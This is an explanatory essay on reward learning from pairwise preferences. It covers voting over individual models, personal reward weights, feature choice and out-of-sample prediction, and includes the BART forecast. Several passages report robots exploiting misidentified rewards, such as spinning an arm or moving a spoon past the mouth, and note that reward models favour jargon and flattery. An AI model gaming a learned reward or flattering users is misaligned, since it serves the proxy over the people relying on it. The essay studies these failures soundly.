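Suppose three people help decide which organizations receive donated food. Each organization has one score for need and one for closeness to the donor. In 20 questions that each compare two organizations, the only difference is that one has an extra point for need. In another 20, the only difference is an extra point for closeness.

| | Chose the needier organization | Chose the closer organization | Fitted weights (need, closeness) |
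|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 | (0.41, 0.85) |
| Voter 2 | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 | (0.41, 0.85) |
| Voter 3 | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 | (2.20, 0) |
| All three pooled | 42 of 60 | 38 of 60 | (0.85, 0.55) |

Each question varies only one feature, so each Bradley-Terry weight is the logarithm of the odds. For example, voter 1's weight on need is ln(12/8).

Three new organizations could take the next donation: Needy, with scores of (2, 0); Close, with (0, 2); and Balanced, with (1, 1). The pooled model gives Needy a reward of 1.69, Balanced 1.39 and Close 1.09, so the food goes to Needy. The separate models predict that Voters 1 and 2 would rank them Close, Balanced, Needy, and that Voter 3 would rank them in the reverse order. A Borda vote then gives Close 4 points, Balanced 3 and Needy 2, so the food goes to Close.

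The pooled fit gives Voter 3 extra influence because Voter 3 chose the needier organization more consistently than the other voters followed any preference. There is a utilitarian case for Needy if Voter 3 was consistent because the outcome matters more to them, but no reason for the extra influence if they merely read the questions more carefully. We can't tell from the answers which explanation is right, and a vote avoids the question by counting every ballot equally.

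Voting on predictions also recovers some guarantees that a single linear reward loses. If every voter's model ranks one new candidate above another, Borda does too. The group's ranking also no longer has to be feasible. In the earlier four-reply election, Borda put Mixed first, which no linear reward could do. However, these guarantees apply to the predicted preferences, which may differ from the real ones.

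One disadvantage is that Borda's order of two candidates can depend on the others, as the paraphrase of Neutral showed. In an example from *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, one voter ranks five candidates x, u, v, y, w and another ranks them y, w, x, u, v. Candidate x beats y by 6 points to 5. If u and v drop out, y beats x by 3 points to 2, a reversal that a fixed reward function can't produce.

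A vote also doesn't produce a reward that a developer can use to train a language model. To get one, the developer would have to compare each new reply with a fixed set of other replies, and the choice of that set would affect the reward.

### Cars, food and kidneys

The largest early project used data from Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a car with failed brakes should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* fitted a separate linear model to each of 1.3 million visitors, using 18.3 million comparisons, or about 14 per visitor. The 23 features included whether pedestrians were crossing legally and counts of 20 types of character, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs.

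Because a car has only a split second to decide, the researchers averaged all the weight vectors in advance instead of putting these models to a vote. The system then chose the candidate with the highest average score. They proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters with a single averaged model. If a's score is at least as high as b's, the model makes any ranking with a above b at least as likely as the same ranking with a and b swapped. Borda, Copeland and every other rule that treats candidates alike and never penalizes one for moving up therefore makes the highest-scoring candidate a winner.

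So the averaging resolves the disagreements, not the voting rule. Averaging can give a different result from a vote. In the food example, the average weights are (1.00, 0.56), which put Needy first. On the Moral Machine data, the averaged model agreed with an estimated Borda vote of the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two candidates and 95.1% with ten. Both figures compare two calculations based on the same fitted models, and the researchers had no record of what the visitors would have chosen together.

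The individual models were also uncertain, because 14 answers cannot determine 23 weights. Simulations with 20 voters, ten features and five candidates compared a Borda vote of the fitted models with one of the true models. The two votes picked the same winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% with 100. With 20 features, the figures were 74.6% and 88.2%.

The 412 Food Rescue project did put the predictions to a vote. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how participants built 23 individual models with the project's eight features. Each participant answered 40 to 50 randomly generated comparisons, and 13 later answered another 50 to 100. The researchers tried more complicated models but kept linear ones, which predicted well and were easy to explain.

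Fourteen participants then judged 50 new pairs. Each person's model predicted between 56% and 94% of their answers, averaging 83%. The same people had written their own scoring rules by assigning points to each feature, and these rules predicted 78% on average. Ten of the 15 people who chose between the two models preferred the one fitted to their comparisons.

For each donation, every person's model ranks all the eligible organizations, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. On average, participants wanted the nonprofit's staff to have 46% of the voting power, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Three employees took part, so each has about 15% of the voting power. If a single model is instead fitted to everyone's comparisons, people who answer more comparisons have more influence unless the developer corrects for it.

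A human dispatcher sees the twelve highest-ranked organizations and makes the final decision. Lee and colleagues report that the list often left out the first choice of every stakeholder group, which fits Borda's tendency to favor broadly acceptable candidates. Seven participants asked to see those first choices as well.

The researchers also ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. It would have spread them more evenly than the human dispatchers did, with the half of the organizations that received the least getting about 20% of the donations instead of 5%. The median delivery distance would have fallen from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. This test did not measure whether the participants would have agreed with the algorithm's decisions.

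The kidney-exchange project by Freedman and colleagues used one pooled model and no vote, though it is often grouped with these two. According to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, the answers of 289 workers determined one weight for each of eight simplified patient types. When several matchings of donors and patients allowed the same number of transplants, the algorithm chose the one whose patients had the highest total weight.

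The paper objects that these weights measure how often people prefer one patient to another, not how much more society gains from treating that patient. Suppose one matching would save patients with weights of 9 and 1, and another would save two patients with weights of 6 each. The totals are 10 and 12, so the algorithm picks the second. If the workers held the same views but answered more consistently, doubling every log-odds, all the weights would be squared. The totals would then be 82 and 72, and the algorithm would pick the first.

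*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) later fitted one model per country, rather than per person, to the Moral Machine data and simulated 100 rounds of voting with 100 candidates in each. It used candidates that the countries disagreed about, because random ones usually produced very similar preferences. That similarity may help explain why averaging changed so few winners in the original system.

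Others have used language models to make the predictions. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) fine-tuned six models to predict individual citizens' views on policies. The models were generally more accurate than a rule that inferred each person's views from their declared political orientation. *Generative Social Choice* describes a 2024 system in which a language model also writes the candidates, which are statements meant to win broad agreement. A voting rule then combines rankings of these statements.

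### Which voting rules tolerate wrong predictions?

A voting rule is robust to prediction errors if it usually gives the same result on the predicted ballots as on the real ones. Lee and colleagues chose Borda partly because Kahng and colleagues, a group that overlaps with theirs, had proved robustness guarantees for it in 2019.

An example shows why Borda can be more robust than a rule based on majorities. Suppose 100 people rank six candidates. Sixty of them rank a just above b, and the other 40 rank b first and a last. Models make more mistakes when two candidates are close together, so suppose they order a and b correctly for 60% of the first group and 95% of the second. The predicted number of people who prefer a is then

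60 × 0.60 + 40 × 0.05 = 38

In reality, 60 people prefer a, so the predicted majority is wrong. More voters with the same pattern of errors would only make this mistake more certain. The Copeland rule and other rules that depend on which candidate wins each majority can therefore give a different result.

Borda counts each of the 60 close preferences as one point and each of the 40 strong ones as five, so b leads by 140 points on the real ballots. If each error only swaps a and b, b leads by about 168 points on the predicted ballots, and the result doesn't change. A majority of the real ballots still prefer a, so this stability doesn't make b the right choice. Someone who wants the majority to decide would have to accept a less robust rule or make better predictions.

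Independent errors also tend to cancel out as the number of voters grows. In the ten-feature simulations with 30 comparisons per voter, going from 20 to 40 voters raised the share of correct winners from 84.3% to 89.3%. But if all the models leave out something that people care about, they will err in the same direction, and no voting rule can correct that.

### Shared features with personal weights

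Separate models require many answers from each person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, reduce this burden by sharing most of the model. Person h's reward for reply y to prompt x is

r_h(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), w_h⟩

Here φ is a neural network, shared by everyone, that turns the prompt and reply into d features, and w_h contains person h's weights. Training fits φ and the weights of all the original raters together, using comparisons labeled with each rater's ID. For a new person, the developer freezes φ and fits only w_h. This is ordinary logistic regression on difference vectors, with as few as 32 weights in the main experiments.

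The raters' answers now have to support predictions about new people as well as new replies. Suppose m randomly chosen raters give n answers each, and the loss on each answer is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a fixed model, Barreto and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss in the data differs from the average loss in the population by at most

(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

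V_within is the variance of the loss across one person's answers, averaged over people. V_between is the variance across people of each person's average loss. More answers per rater reduce only the contribution of V_within. Suppose V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. With 60 raters and 100 answers each, the bound is 0.062, and even unlimited answers from the same 60 people would reduce it only to 0.061. If 6,000 raters gave one answer each, the bound would be 0.008.

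The bound is smallest when every answer comes from a different person, but such data could not reveal personal tastes. If nobody answers twice, a population split evenly between two strong preferences looks the same as one where everyone is indifferent. A developer therefore needs many raters and several answers from each.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on 500 artificial users excluded from training. Each user liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a reply, such as its length or number of adverbs. The network learned its own features from the answers of 60 other artificial users. A pooled model correctly predicted 62.6% of the new users' choices.

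| Answers from each new user | Accuracy with personal weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

When a person had given five answers or fewer, their personal weights did worse than the pooled model, so a developer would do better to start new users with the pooled model and adjust it gradually.

Personal weights are not enough if the features come from a pooled model. Refitting only the pooled model's last layer to each user's ten answers gave an accuracy of 62.9%, almost the same as before. This is probably because pooled training discards what people disagree about. If half the raters like long replies and the other half dislike them, length doesn't help predict the average answer, so training does little to make the network represent it.

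These artificial users suited the method because their preferences were weighted sums of a few properties. A second test used existing reward models in place of users, and the method matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. But reward models reflect averages over many people, so neither test measures accuracy for individuals. Barreto and colleagues mention that Shenfeld and colleagues, who proposed the same design at about the same time, ran a small experiment with human users.

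Barreto and colleagues use personal weights to give people different replies, not to hold a vote. If 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% prefer another, any single choice disappoints about half of them, but a chatbot that answers each person separately can give both groups what they want. A vote is useful when one decision affects everyone, as with a food donation. The researchers acknowledge that personal rewards may encourage a chatbot to flatter people and reinforce their existing opinions.

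### Objections to modelling each person

When each person gives only a few answers, one option is to assume that people's weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help to estimate each person's weights. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* cites work by Kim and colleagues in which this assumption improved predictions on the Moral Machine data. But the fewer answers a person gives, the more their predicted ballot resembles the average, so the vote may not reflect a minority's views.

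Accuracy figures can hide this. Suppose 80% of people prefer a to b. A model that predicts a for everyone is 80% accurate, but its predictions show unanimous support for a. A model that gets a random 20% of each group wrong is equally accurate, but its predictions show 68% support. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) found a similar problem in real data from online consultations, where participants can't vote on every proposal and models fill in the missing votes. In four consultations with more than 90,000 participants and a million votes, models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of opinion.

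**Privacy.** Fitting a personal model requires knowing which answers came from the same person, which a pooled fit doesn't. Barreto and colleagues point out that the rater IDs don't have to identify anyone, and that each person's weights can be learned locally. Local learning reduces the amount of personal data in one place, but the weights are still a record of someone's values, and a central vote would need either the weights or the ballots they produce.

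In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) argue that one person can have several priorities with no settled way to trade them off. Someone who wants both to save as many lives as possible and to protect their family may be unable to choose between saving their mother and saving 1,000 other people, but a forced comparison still records an answer.

Other priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions. A person who wants harm to be spread fairly between groups may not know whom to spare in one case without knowing what happens in the others. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can entirely miss the strongest priorities of this kind. Well-chosen features can sometimes help, as in the food project, where the number of weeks since an organization's last donation let participants take earlier decisions into account.

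The food project also showed that people's answers depend on how researchers ask. One employee emphasized travel time when comparing organizations, but poverty and income when writing a scoring rule. A representative of a recipient organization chose his own rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, over the fitted model, which predicted 90%, because he trusted the rule more than his answers. Pooling the data would not have made these preferences more stable, but separate models at least let people inspect and reject the model of their own preferences.

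Flanigan and Si suggest letting people say they can't decide. In their simulations, this considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences, because indecision shows that the competing considerations are either evenly matched or both weak.

Training a whole language model for each person would be far too expensive. Barreto and colleagues say that even fitting all 2 billion parameters of their small model separately for 500 users would be infeasible. But if everyone shares the same features and each person has only 32 weights of their own, the 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors would need about 42 million weights in total, which is 2% of the number of parameters in that one small model. The network has to compute a reply's features only once, and each person's score then takes 32 multiplications. Asking every person for 30 answers would probably cost more than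 the computation.

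## Which features should the reward model see?

Two replies to the grieving user might both make three practical suggestions and leave out religion, but one might be gentle and the other brusque. Both have the feature vector (0, 3), so the model must give them the same reward and predict that each will be preferred half the time, even if everyone prefers the gentle one. More comparisons can't change this. The model generalizes only through its features, so poorly chosen features limit every prediction about a new candidate.

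### When a feature is missing

A missing feature can also distort the weights of the remaining features. Suppose people's reward is 0.5 for each suggestion plus 1.5 for a gentle tone, and every comparison pairs a gentle reply that has two suggestions with a brusque one that has three. The gentle reply has a reward higher by 1 and wins 73% of the time. If the model's only feature is the number of suggestions, it can match this result only with a weight of −1 per suggestion. If two new replies are both gentle, but one has five suggestions and the other has two, people would choose the one with five 82% of the time, but the model predicts 5%.

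*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this kind of failure with a simulated robot that feeds a patient. The preferences depended partly on whether the food reached the patient's mouth. When the reward model had information about the food, a robot trained on the learned reward succeeded in 97% of trials. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded in only 4%. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of trials without observing the food, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to carry out the task.

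### When an irrelevant feature takes the weight

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, so the data can't separate the effect of size from that of color.

Suppose people choose a large red box over a small blue one 90% of the time, which means its score must be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. If the features come from an embedding in which a change of color moves the vector twice as far as a change of size, a model fitted with a slight penalty on large weights attributes 1.76 of this difference to color and 0.44 to size. It then gives a large blue box a 21% chance of beating a small red one.

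Tien and colleagues showed in 2022 that the problem can persist with plentiful data. For each of three simulated tasks with a known true reward, they mixed random actions into an expert robot's behavior to create 324 trajectories of varying quality, and labeled all 52,326 pairs by true reward. They then fitted a small neural network to the labels, tested it on pairs of new trajectories, and trained a robot to maximize the learned reward.

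| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards were higher for the robots in the third column than for the more successful ones in the fourth, so the problem was the rewards, not the robots' training. In the reaching task, faster joint movement correlated with slightly higher reward in the data, and the trained arm just spun very fast. In the feeding task, nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the patient's head.

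Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint velocities greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help with feeding, because the network used a relevant feature, distance from the mouth, in the wrong form.

Those networks were tiny by current standards, but Hwang and colleagues found the same fault in 2026. Their simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, which was always the same color during training. A standard Bradley-Terry model trained on camera images of a pulling task ranked every test pair correctly when the colors stayed the same, but only 5% of pairs when the researchers swapped the cubes' colors. Training on four tasks together, with the larger cube red in two and blue in the other two, raised accuracy on the swapped colors to 59%.

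Their remedy raised it to 98% by attaching a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A frozen language model turns the reason into a vector, and the method splits each trajectory's embedding into a part along this vector and a part at right angles to it. Training makes the first part account for the choice and pushes the second to contribute equally to both candidates' rewards. In a version without images, giving reasons for a quarter of the comparisons raised post-swap accuracy on a picking task from 54% to 78%. A program generated all the choices and reasons, whereas real people might give vague or mistaken reasons.

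Chatbot reward models can give undue weight to features like jargon. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite replies so that each pair differed mainly in one feature. They collected human judgments on 100 pairs per feature and tested four reward models on the rewritten pairs. The models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time about jargon, and also about vagueness. The four models share a public training dataset. In a sample of that dataset, when only one of two replies contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54% of the time.

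To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs whose rejected replies they had rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but rose from 13% to 17% for lists and from 41% to 44% for flattery. People liked lists about as much as the original reward models did, so training against lists moved the models away from people's preferences. The method works only if the developer knows which features people don't care about.

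Other methods try to make the reward insensitive to such features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) takes two answers to the same question, pairs them with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither is relevant to the new question. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the learned representation into factors that should affect the reward and factors that should not, such as length and style.

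### When features matter only in combination

A robot carrying a cup across a kitchen should keep away from a hot stove but can take the short route past a cold one. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) uses this example of a feature whose importance depends on the situation. A linear reward gives distance from the stove the same weight in both cases. Adding the stove's temperature as a second feature doesn't help, because the temperature is the same for both routes in a comparison and cancels.

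Suppose a route that keeps its distance from the stove has a lead of 1.5 when the stove is hot, so people choose it 82% of the time, and a lead of −0.5 when the stove is cold, so they choose it 38% of the time. If half the comparisons involve a hot stove, the best linear fit gives distance a weight of 0.40, and the detour always scores higher. Adding a third feature, distance multiplied by temperature, lets the model reproduce both leads exactly. With temperature equal to 1 for hot and 0 for cold, the weights are −0.5 on distance and 2 on the product.

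The same difficulty arises with chatbots when a joke suits one prompt but not another. But a developer can't simply add every pairwise product of the features, because there can be too many. Eight features have 28 such products, while an embedding of 768 numbers has 294,528.

A neural network can represent combinations without such products, but it may not learn them. In Tien and colleagues' scratching task, the robot had to touch the right spot, limit its force, and move far enough from its previous point of contact. The robot failed even though the network received all the necessary measurements. More data and larger networks didn't solve the problem, but performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input indicating whether the robot had just completed a scratch.

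Forsey-Smerek and colleagues instead ask people about one feature at a time. For example, a person sees two situations and picks the one in which the robot better respects the need to keep away from the stove, or says they are equal. The method uses these answers to learn how the situation should change the feature's value, then uses ordinary comparisons to determine the weights. With simulated users, it needed a tenth as many ordinary comparisons as methods that learn a general representation from several tasks, though both approaches first used other questions to learn their features (100 in one experiment). The 12 participants in a user study could answer the questions about single features, and they differed in how they wanted the robot to adapt.

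### Finer features and visible disagreement

More detailed features can help with all of these faults, but Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the most detailed embedding available can be a poor choice when people disagree, because it can expose preferences that no single reward fits.

Let p be the probability, averaged over annotators, that a person prefers reply y to reply y′. Let q be the average of p over all the pairs that the embedding can't distinguish from this one. The excess loss is the amount by which a reward model's average logistic loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows p for every pair. It splits exactly into two parts:

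excess loss = E[KL(p ‖ q)] + E[KL(q ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y′)))]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and E is the average over prompts and pairs. The first part, the *embedding loss*, measures the information lost when different replies receive the same features. The second, the *agreement cost*, measures how far the reward model is from matching the preferences that can still be recovered from the features. The split is exact because the model makes the same prediction for all pairs the embedding can't distinguish, so averaging over those pairs replaces p with q in the second part.

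In one example, three replies have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first.

A coarse embedding keeps only the first feature, so the first and third replies get the same embedding. The second reply loses to one of them and beats the other by the same margin, so q is 1/2 for every pair. Equal rewards for all three replies match q exactly, so all the excess loss is embedding loss.

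A fine embedding keeps both features and distinguishes all three replies, so the embedding loss is zero. But the log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 ln 2 instead of zero, so no rewards can reproduce them. The best fit again gives all three replies equal rewards, and all of the excess loss is now agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) P

Here e is the mean squared difference between p and q. P is the probability that three random replies form a cycle in which each majority, as measured by q, is at least 1/2 + δ. Each cycle is weighted in proportion to q(1 − q) for its most lopsided pair. ℓ is the log-odds of a majority of 1/2 + δ. The table uses δ = 1/6, which matches the two-thirds majorities.

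| | Coarse embedding | Fine embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding loss | 0.038 | 0 |
| Agreement cost | 0 | 0.038 |
| Total excess loss | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Lower bound | 0.037 | 0.012 |

Adding features can only reduce e. It can also increase P, because a cycle needs three replies with distinct representations, and a coarse embedding may represent them identically or average out the majority preferences between them. As e approaches zero, any sufficiently strong cycles in people's actual preferences must appear in q.

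Adding features never raises the lowest possible excess loss, because a reward model can still give the same scores as before without using them. In the example, this loss stays at 0.038 in total but moves from one part to the other. The bound therefore doesn't imply Dong and colleagues' conclusion that the best embedding may have an intermediate size.

The bound also excludes rewards that predict a more lopsided result than q for even one pair. The best fit in Xing's example violates this condition, which Dong and colleagues call mild. That fit predicts that X will beat Z 73% of the time, but the true figure is 60%.

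Their experiments used synthetic preferences and three real datasets: Jester (joke ratings), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot dialogues). The synthetic annotators shared a ranking but also had conflicting tastes that could produce cycles. The researchers embedded the real data with pretrained sentence encoders. At each embedding size, they fitted one score to each group of items that the embedding couldn't distinguish.

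As the embedding grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose in all four datasets. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate size. If each larger embedding contains the smaller ones, as in the synthetic data, an exact fit can't produce such a minimum, so the minimum probably reflects incomplete fitting. Extra features can also cause overfitting, which worsens predictions for new pairs, but these experiments measured fit to the pooled preferences over the whole dataset.

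A developer can also train in rounds by fitting a reward, shifting the replies toward those with high rewards, and fitting again. Dong and colleagues prove that neither e nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next. The process can settle only when all remaining replies have the same reward, because until then each round shifts more weight to those with higher rewards.

A lower agreement cost is not a benefit in itself. An embedding that gives every reply the same features has an agreement cost of zero, but the resulting reward model is useless. In the three-reply example, the people are equally divided under both embeddings. A developer using the coarse one sees even splits and may conclude that nobody cares much. The fine one reveals the cycle, so the developer can respond with a lottery or with separate models for different people.

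Leaving out a feature can still be right, even if it hides a disagreement among voters, when the feature shouldn't affect the decision. For example, a food charity might leave out the religion of the people an organization serves, even if some voters would favor people of their own religion. How well the model fits pooled preferences can't settle which features should count. Leaving a feature out also may not remove its influence if another feature, such as the neighborhood, is closely correlated with it.

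### Hand-chosen, frozen and learned features

Hand-chosen features are the easiest to inspect. The inputs in Tien and colleagues' tasks had names, so the researchers could trace the arm's spinning to a reward that rose with joint velocity. The numbers in a language model's embedding have no such labels, and their meaning can shift if training also changes the embedding.

A reward model that sees fewer features also needs less data. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) show in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that the best achievable mean squared error in reward differences is proportional to d/n when all d features may matter and to (k/n) ln(d/k) when only k of them do, where n is the number of comparisons.

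If ten of 2,048 features matter, the numerator is 2,048 for a method that treats all the features as potentially relevant, 53 for one that has to find the ten, and 10 if the developer knows them in advance. Up to constant factors, finding the right features therefore takes about five times as many comparisons as knowing them, and treating all the features as potentially relevant takes about 200 times as many as knowing them.

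Finding the exact best set of k features generally takes too much computation, but penalizing the sum of the absolute weights comes close under some conditions on the data. Yao and colleagues found that such methods also improved accuracy on language-model data. The gain depends on how the embedding represents what people care about, because a single property such as politeness may be spread over hundreds of its numbers.

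*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that small models trained on frozen embeddings did as well as fine-tuned language models, or better, when labels were scarce or noisy. The embeddings came from Gemma 2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. The experiments used 500 to 10,000 comparisons, with about 5% to 45% of the labels wrong. On judgments of harmlessness, the small models did about as well as the fine-tuned ones throughout. On helpfulness, a fine-tuned Gemma 2B did better, and it gained more from additional and cleaner labels. Another reward model supplied the labels, so the results don't show how either approach handles disagreement between people.

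Training and testing with frozen embeddings took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 79 minutes on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) similarly freezes the language model because retraining all of it during reinforcement learning would take too much computation. It also cites evidence that refitting only the last layer on a small dataset can make a network more robust. Refitting that layer could correct a confusion between size and color if the embedding represents both and the new comparisons vary them separately.

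*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found that a linear reward head on a frozen embedding picks up different signals depending on which layer it reads and which comparisons it is trained on.

Hand-chosen features work for any new candidate on which they can be measured, but the model can't score a quality that nobody listed. An embedding can represent any text, including qualities that never varied in the comparisons. Features learned with the reward can adapt to the task but may overfit the compared candidates. In one test by Tien and colleagues, a larger network was closer than a smaller one to the true reward on the training trajectories (a distance of 0.21 versus 0.23). It was farther away on the trajectories that robots produced after training on the learned rewards (0.71 versus 0.60).

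Hwang and colleagues also tested learned features on a task missing from the training data, in which a robot moves an object to a target. A standard model chose the better trajectory 55% of the time, little better than guessing, and the stricter version of their method did so 66% of the time.

A short list of features is probably the better choice for decisions like food donation, where people can name most of what matters. A chatbot's replies vary in too many ways for a short list to cover, so developers need embeddings. They can still rewrite replies to change one named feature at a time, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, and check whether the reward changes in the direction people want.

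## How well do fitted models predict choices between new candidates in practice?

A fair test uses choices left out of the fitting, but such tests differ in how new the candidates are. A test can use new pairs of familiar candidates, new candidates of the same kind, replies to unfamiliar prompts, or replies found by searching for a high reward. One of the earliest tests was demanding because it involved a way of traveling to work that nobody in the data had used.

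### Forecasting the passengers of an unopened railway

While San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) railway was being built, McFadden's team set out to predict how many commuters would use it. Their conditional logit model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options, again with a linear reward r. The probability that a person chooses option i is exp(r(i)) divided by the sum of exp(r(j)) over all available options j.

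*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) describes how the forecast turned out. Train fitted the weights to the choices of 771 workers who could drive alone, share a car, walk to a bus or drive to a bus. The features included cost relative to wages, riding time, walking time and waiting time. BART then added three options, which were walking, taking a bus or driving to a station. Train calculated the times and costs of these options and assumed that they otherwise resembled the corresponding ways of taking a bus.

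| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus, reached on foot | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Bus, reached by car | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All BART | 12.3% | 6.8% |

The model predicted nearly twice as many BART commuters as there were, because it expected far too many people to walk to the station.

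Yet the forecast is famous for its accuracy. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden reports a predicted BART share of 6.3% and an actual share of 6.2%, against an official forecast of about 15%. Train's figures give the same two numbers if we exclude the option of walking to BART and the four people who chose it. The close match therefore seems to depend on a correction that the team could make only after the trains were running. It is also partly luck, because only about 40 people in the sample used BART, which gives the actual share a standard error of about one percentage point. McFadden concedes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons" and had overestimated people's willingness to walk.

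Without the correction, the model's forecast was not much better than that of the railway's planners. According to another article in ACCESS Magazine (2016), BART initially forecast 258,500 riders in 1975, but the actual number was 131,400.

Train looked for the cause of the error and found no evidence that people valued a minute on BART differently from a minute on a bus. But when Train refitted the model to choices made after the opening, walking to BART had a significant disadvantage that none of the listed features explained. No earlier option had this disadvantage, so no amount of earlier data could have revealed it. The recorded walking times to buses were also probably too short, which would explain why the model predicted too many bus riders.

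### Red buses and blue buses

Train also suspected a known weakness of the logit formula. Bierlaire illustrates it in *Nested logit* with a car and a bus that take equally long, where travel time is the only feature. The model gives each a share of one half. If some of the buses are red and the others blue, and the analyst lists them as two options, all three options have the same reward, so each gets one third. The car's predicted share falls by a third because the buses are split by color, when a sensible forecast would leave it at one half and give each bus one quarter.

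In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) discusses the same problem with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in color and trim. He credits the economist Gérard Debreu with pointing it out in 1960. The formula treats the random part of a person's taste as independent for each option, but someone who prefers the pony to one bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to the other.

The usual remedy, the nested logit model, lets similar options share part of their randomness. In EPFL's *Nested logit models*, the car's share becomes 1/(1 + 2^s), where s falls from 1 when the two buses are as different from each other as from the car to 0 when they are interchangeable. The car's share therefore rises from one third to one half as the buses become more alike.

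In the BART forecast, five of the seven options were forms of public transport, and the model overestimated their combined share by 37%. Kenneth Train also tried two models that group these options together, but they still overestimated the share by 35% and 22%, so the similarity between these options explains at most part of the error.

A reward model fitted to pairs can overstate the importance of small improvements. Suppose people are evenly split between a pony and a bicycle, and 95% prefer a bicycle with a bell to the same bicycle without one. The Bradley-Terry formula multiplies the odds, 1 to 1 and 19 to 1, and predicts that 95% will prefer the bicycle with the bell to the pony. In reality, the bell would change few people's minds. Similarly, the model can give a large weight to a small improvement that nearly everyone notices between two similar replies, and that weight is then too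 large when the replies differ in more fundamental ways.

### New pairs and new replies

Predicting new pairs of familiar candidates is the easiest case. On Chatbot Arena, where the candidates are whole chatbots, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) counts 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, or more than 26,000 for each. With that much data, a score fitted separately for each chatbot is enough to predict new pairings, whereas a reply in ordinary training data typically appears in only one comparison.

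Sun, Shen and Ton used more than 12,000 training runs to test how well small models on frozen embeddings choose between new replies. Three language models and their fine-tuned versions wrote replies to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing "golden" reward model, instead of people, labeled up to 40,000 pairs. The small models then chose the best of 500 replies to each new prompt, and the golden model scored their choices.

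The researchers compared a Bradley-Terry fit with an ordinary classifier, which needs only to rank replies correctly, not reproduce the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The classifier generally chose better replies, though Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Bradley-Terry's performance fell faster as the labels got noisier.

The fitted models' choices also depended on which replies the golden model had compared. When each training pair consisted of the two middle-ranked replies out of ten, the fitted models often chose replies no better than the language model's usual ones. Pairs of the best and worst replies avoided this problem, but a developer can't find such pairs without already having a reward model. Randomly chosen pairs differed in quality about as little as the middle-ranked ones. Comparing replies to different prompts produced larger differences and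 better choices, although such comparisons might be harder for people than for a golden model.

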